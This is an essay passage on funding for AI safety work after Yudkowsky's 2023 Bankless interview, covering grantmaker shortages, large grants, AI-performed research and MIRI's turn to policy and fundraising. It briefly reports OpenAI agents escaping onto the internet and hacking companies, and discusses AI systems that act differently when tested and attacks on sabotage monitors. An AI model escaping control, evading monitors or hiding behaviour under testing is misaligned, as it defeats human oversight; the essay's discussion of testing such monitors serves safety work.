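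It is too early to spend the pledged money. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) points out that the pledge is voluntary and can be withdrawn, and its value moves with the share price. The company matches employees' gifts by up to three to one, but many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Global health and animal charities also hope to receive some of the money. People took a similar risk in 2022 when they left their jobs because they expected grants from FTX, which then collapsed.

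### Too few people to give it away

By 2026 the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, was saying that its main constraint was staff time to evaluate projects. Muehlhauser (2026) wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that a new grantmaker on its AI teams would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. Perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide do this job.

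There is some independent reason to believe Muehlhauser, though he was advertising jobs and so had a reason to make them sound important. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled its staff in about a year, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. Julian Hazell, who used to work there, reported that the impact per dollar stayed about the same. If good projects had been running out, the extra staff would probably have found worse ones. But the funder is judging its own grants, in a field where results are hard to check.

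The blogger Scott Alexander was puzzled by Muehlhauser's appeal. He could name five organisations that could each use another $10 million. He had also helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from the investor Jaan Tallinn. That fund takes on temporary evaluators who spend a month or two deciding where millions of dollars should go. Alexander asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same if this method works, and said the Survival and Flourishing Fund ought to stop using it if it doesn't.

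Muehlhauser replied that some groups deliberately look for other donors so as not to depend on one, and that some could use more money but not well enough to meet his bar. Others were waiting for his staff to look at them again. He also said that much of the work is now spotting a gap, designing an organisation to fill it and finding somebody to run it, which takes far longer than answering applications. This explains why he wants more staff, but it doesn't quite answer Alexander, because a group waiting for review could have been funded sooner if the funder had been willing to check less carefully. Another participant had the impression that funders were already investigating grants less rigorously than a year earlier.

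Another commenter calculated that there were 28 people in the field per grantmaker, based on 1,400 people and 50 grantmakers, and thought one grantmaker should manage more than that. A Coefficient Giving employee replied that the number that matters is how many people could do the work if funded. The commenter was unconvinced and suggested that perhaps some grantmakers should do the work themselves.

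The biggest funder also can't pay for some kinds of work, however many people it hires. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, a private foundation, which isn't allowed to fund political campaigns and can do little to support lobbying. So a campaign group may be short of money while research groups have plenty.

Coefficient Giving's recent grants also test two of Yudkowsky's doubts. In 2023 he wasn't sure that Redwood Research could scale with more money, and in 2026 Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million for it over two years. He also doubted that money could bring in mathematicians like Terence Tao. Twelve days after first talking to Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist, the funder approved $10 million to help him set up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. Its largest AI safety grant to date, $160 million, went to a new alignment organisation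 under Geoffrey Irving. Serious groups can evidently absorb more than the $50 million that Yudkowsky wasn't sure what to do with, but it is too early to tell whether they will produce alignment in return.

### Buying research from AI systems

When Yudkowsky spoke, a donor who wanted research had to find a researcher. That is less true now. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The model took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, enough to pay the researcher in the invented example for less than five months. Many donors could afford that, though one success is a poor guide to the average cost of a result, since failed attempts cost money too.

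Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It covers all AI research and development at the company, so the share for alignment could be quite different.

HAWK was a convenient target because other cryptographers could check the attack. Its designers withdrew the scheme the next day. Some alignment work can be checked in the same way, and more money gets more of it done. For example, if a developer claims that a monitor will catch an AI that tries to sabotage its work, a donor can pay for thousands of hours of AI labour to look for a way past the monitor, and anyone can rerun an attempt that succeeds.

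Even a long run of failed attacks is weak evidence that a system is safe, since HAWK survived two years of expert review before a model broke it. The evidence is weaker still if the system is more capable than its attackers or behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested. AI labour can easily show that a safety method is bad, but somebody still has to judge the argument that a method is good enough for a superhuman system.

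Cheap AI labour should therefore relieve the shortage of people who run experiments more than the shortage of people who can assess them. The employers MATS interviewed expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, and more people with the judgement to choose a problem and notice when an AI's work is poor. They said experienced engineers already catch badly designed AI-written code, while juniors often accept it and somebody has to rewrite it later.

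The invented fund could now spend its remaining $7.5 million on computing and get a great many results, but its staff would still have time to assess only a few of them. AI systems might eventually help assess them too, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that people who run fellowships are usually still very sceptical of letting AI review even applicants' CVs.

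## What listeners, donors, MIRI and Yudkowsky did afterwards

Most of the people arguing about money, talent and judgement already worked on AI safety or funded it. The crypto audience that had just heard Yudkowsky was more interested in whether AI would kill everyone. Yudkowsky had dismissed political solutions on the podcast but soon changed his mind, and by the end of 2025 MIRI was asking the public for $6 million to help persuade governments to stop the race to build superintelligence.

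### What the audience asked

Adams took the conversation hard. When he recorded the introduction soon afterwards, he told Hoffman he was going to need some help, and Hoffman offered to put his "psych hat" on, according to *Full Transcript*.

Besides pointing listeners to MIRI's website, Bankless offered a set of 100 digital collectibles on the Ethereum blockchain. The artwork came from about twenty seconds of the interview in which Yudkowsky says nobody knows how to create a good AI. On the sale page, Bankless' *We're All Gonna Die* (2023), the hosts promised MIRI 10% of the proceeds but gave no total. MIRI's share was probably small compared with the $50 million Yudkowsky had talked about, since each token would have had to sell for $5 million to raise that much for MIRI.

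The follow-up session on Twitter was also a call about the collectibles. Listeners asked how an AI stuck on the internet could act in the physical world, why it wouldn't just fly off and leave humans alone, and whether Yudkowsky was only the latest in a long line of doomsayers. Nobody in the published part asked what to fund. The published version leaves out roughly the first 15 minutes, which a commenter on *Transcript* described as promotion for Bankless.

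Yudkowsky did praise one kind of research there. When Hoffman asked whether all progress in AI was bad, Yudkowsky replied that a few people in the field were "sort of unabashedly good" and gave the example of Chris Olah, who studies what goes on inside neural networks. But he worried that publishing such work might help others build more powerful systems, and he didn't discuss whether money would produce more of it.

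The transcript drew two comments on the EA Forum, where people often argue about donations, and neither discussed money. One reader warned others to expect days of alarm and depression. The other had searched the web for "diamondoid bacteria" and wondered why only Yudkowsky seemed to use the phrase.

Adams wanted a second opinion on the danger, not a project to fund, and compared himself to a patient consulting other doctors. Bankless later interviewed two of the people Yudkowsky suggested, Paul Christiano and the economist Robin Hanson.

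### Why nobody had a plan for publicity

In July 2023 a long-time LessWrong reader asked why people who had worried about AI for years had no plan for talking to everyone else. The question, *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023), doesn't mention Bankless. The reader had noticed several posts that April about how to explain the danger better, and thought somebody should have prepared slogans, media training, answers to common objections and political contacts long before.

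Someone familiar with the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, blamed a shortage of people. Around 2019, staff there foresaw a quarrel between AI ethics researchers and AI safety researchers. They had practical ideas for preventing it, but nobody had the time. The institute had dozens of topics like this, each big enough for a whole organisation, and a typical one got about a fifth of one junior person's time.

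A researcher at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had already moved from technical work to outreach in 2022, partly because he had met a lot of anxious, well-connected people at a rich person's party. Five months after Yudkowsky's interview, during the wider funding shortage of 2023, his group was short of money and trying to raise enough to pay a writer. At least one outreach group therefore had an obvious use for a fairly small donation.

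The same group had also offered prizes for good arguments about AI risk. One of the organisers said that nearly all the entries were not very good, though some of the ideas proved useful later. Another participant thought a large donor should have spent up to $1 million several years earlier on five to ten accessible books about AI and other dangers. Yudkowsky had been unsure what to do with fifty times that amount. Books also seem more promising than prizes, because a donor can choose a writer with a proven record.

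One person replied that the whole complaint was wrong, because leading AI researchers now took the risk of extinction seriously, newspapers had been sympathetic, and Britain was spending millions on AI safety. In this person's view, outreach had failed only by Yudkowsky's standard, a strict international treaty.

The reader admitted having the benefit of hindsight. In the early 2000s many people expected a bright person to build AI in a basement, and a plan for persuading voters and presidents would have been useless against that. But another participant recalled that people around MIRI and LessWrong had resisted marketing to a mass audience. If that is right, more money wouldn't have helped much, because the people best placed to spend it on publicity didn't want to.

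### Yudkowsky turns to politics

On Bankless, Yudkowsky said that any hope probably lay in a technical solution, since technical problems at least "have solutions in principle". He asked how the United States and China could possibly come to sign a treaty to use nuclear weapons against Russia if it built too large a computing cluster.

In March 2023, weeks after his Bankless appearance, Yudkowsky called in TIME magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large new training runs, under an international agreement that governments would enforce. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and led to a worried question at a White House press briefing.

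MIRI later gave several reasons for changing its mind about talking to the public. GPT-4 and its predecessor had impressed some MIRI staff more than they expected, and their hope of a technical solution in time had fallen further. The public and policymakers were also taking the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. MIRI cited the reception of the Bankless interview as one example, though Yudkowsky had told the hosts that the interview would probably do more harm than good.

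An OpenAI employee who had argued with Yudkowsky about this before ChatGPT thought that Yudkowsky and other pessimists had been far too gloomy about governments, and that they should learn more from the mistake than they were. That seems fair, since Yudkowsky had passed over politics partly because he didn't know how anyone would convince politicians, and in twenty years MIRI had hardly tried to.

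A halt only gives people more time, and Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Yudkowsky that spring, asked what they would do with it. Yudkowsky hoped that people could make themselves more intelligent. He and Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, came to believe that humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at all at its current level of ability. They would rather enhance human minds first, for example by copying them into computers, and let the smarter people work out alignment.

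This view is more drastic than the one he gave Bankless, because it implies that the right researchers don't exist yet, not just that a donor would struggle to find them. It does give donors something else to fund, brain science rather than computer science, but the work would be slow. Nobody can copy a mind into a computer today, and a child born next year with enhanced genes wouldn't be doing research until about 2050, so the plan depends on a very long halt.

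One participant in the July 2023 debate also remembered asking Yudkowsky in 2011 whether an AI would rebel against its constraints as teenagers do. Yudkowsky had replied that this was why nobody should build a human-like AI. Enhanced humans would be human-like by definition, and nobody knows what they would decide to do. Soares answers that enhancing humans is far less risky than building AI, and that it is much clearer what success would look like.

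Since Bankless, Yudkowsky has given donors two causes, a halt to AI development and human enhancement, but neither comes with a list of projects or a budget.

### MIRI changes its work

MIRI had lost faith in its research well before the podcast. Soares wrote in December 2020 that the programme MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". After a long rethink, MIRI made policy and communications its priorities in 2023. Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, wrote that such efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to work. By May 2024 MIRI's stated objective was a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development. If governments won't agree to that yet, MIRI wants them to build an "off switch", the laws and technology they would need to stop a dangerous project later.

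Some people thought MIRI was giving up on research too soon. Bourgon's colleague Lisa Thiergart believed that research was what MIRI did best over the longer term. She expected more from influencing AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from new laws in the next one to three years.

A commenter on the announcement pointed out that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them started from similar assumptions. Physicists once spent decades looking for the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, until Einstein showed that they didn't need it. The commenter wanted more people with different ideas to try. Donors could act on this objection, unlike most objections to MIRI's pessimism, although somebody would still have to judge which unusual ideas were promising.

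Another commenter worried about MIRI's credibility. If alignment seemed to go well for a few years, the public might stop listening to people who had said it was nearly impossible, whether or not the progress was real. In 2026 some researchers did become more optimistic. But the same summer OpenAI's agents got loose on the internet and hacked other companies, as Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recount. (So8res is Soares's username.)

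They wrote that post for the first anniversary of Yudkowsky and Soares's book of the same title. The book reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list in September 2025, and a congressman held up a copy in Congress the following January. MIRI reported that several members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking, and that producing and promoting it had cost far more than it earned.

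MIRI drafted an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence. In October 2026 it updated a memo collecting statements by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures in favour of global cooperation on AI. MIRI was gathering evidence that China might sign the sort of treaty Yudkowsky had found hard to imagine on Bankless.

### Asking for money again

MIRI planned a fundraiser for 2024 but then found it still had just over two years of reserves. It had received the anonymous crypto gift when it was still a technical research institute, and the last part of that gift became available in the year the book came out.

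In December 2025 MIRI finally held a fundraiser. It expected to end the year with $10 million and to spend about $8 million in 2026. It wanted two years' spending in reserve, or $16 million, so it asked for $6 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund would match the first $1.6 million. MIRI said it didn't know whether it would hire one or two more people for its communications team or many more, partly because it didn't know how much money it would have.

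The appeal raised $3.4 million, including the matching grant. This was 57% of the target but MIRI's best result ever. About 350 people gave, more than half of them new donors. Early in 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose fortune also pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, gave $10 million. MIRI wrote in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) that its reserves had roughly tripled. The $3.4 million and the later gifts, added to the $10 million MIRI had expected to hold, come to about $26 million, or a little over three years of spending at the planned rate.

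Crypto seems to have played a smaller part this time. MIRI noted that prices had been down in late 2025 and that crypto donors usually give more in boom years. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists Vitalik Buterin at $5.4 million in total, about what he had given by 2021.

All of this is consistent with what Yudkowsky said about money in 2023. He had acknowledged that the saner groups could use some, and MIRI's appeal was for less than an eighth of the $50 million that had puzzled him.

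Yudkowsky reversed himself on politics, but his new position follows fairly naturally from his pessimism about research. If nobody can align AI in time, a donor can still try to delay it. His idea of paying people to leave AI development had the same aim. At $10 million a person, MIRI's whole 2026 budget wouldn't have paid for one researcher to leave, whereas a treaty would stop all of them. But a treaty is much less certain, and a donor could spend a great deal on it and get nothing.

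MIRI may also have found a use for money that is easier to expand than research, because it doesn't depend on finding rare geniuses. In November 2026 it launched an advertising campaign about the risk of extinction, with plans for a video in cinemas and outdoor advertisements in New York.

It is still hard to tell whether the advertisements work. rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, complained that the video never explains what superintelligence is or why it would kill anyone, and so mainly persuades people that extinction is bad. Someone replied that plenty of viewers already distrust AI companies and would understand. Donors had the same difficulty with the 2025 appeal. In its discussion thread, a commenter apparently from MIRI conceded that outsiders could hardly judge the planned projects by MIRI's past work, because MIRI meant to try things it had never done. MIRI also wanted to hire someone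 to measure which kinds of communication work.
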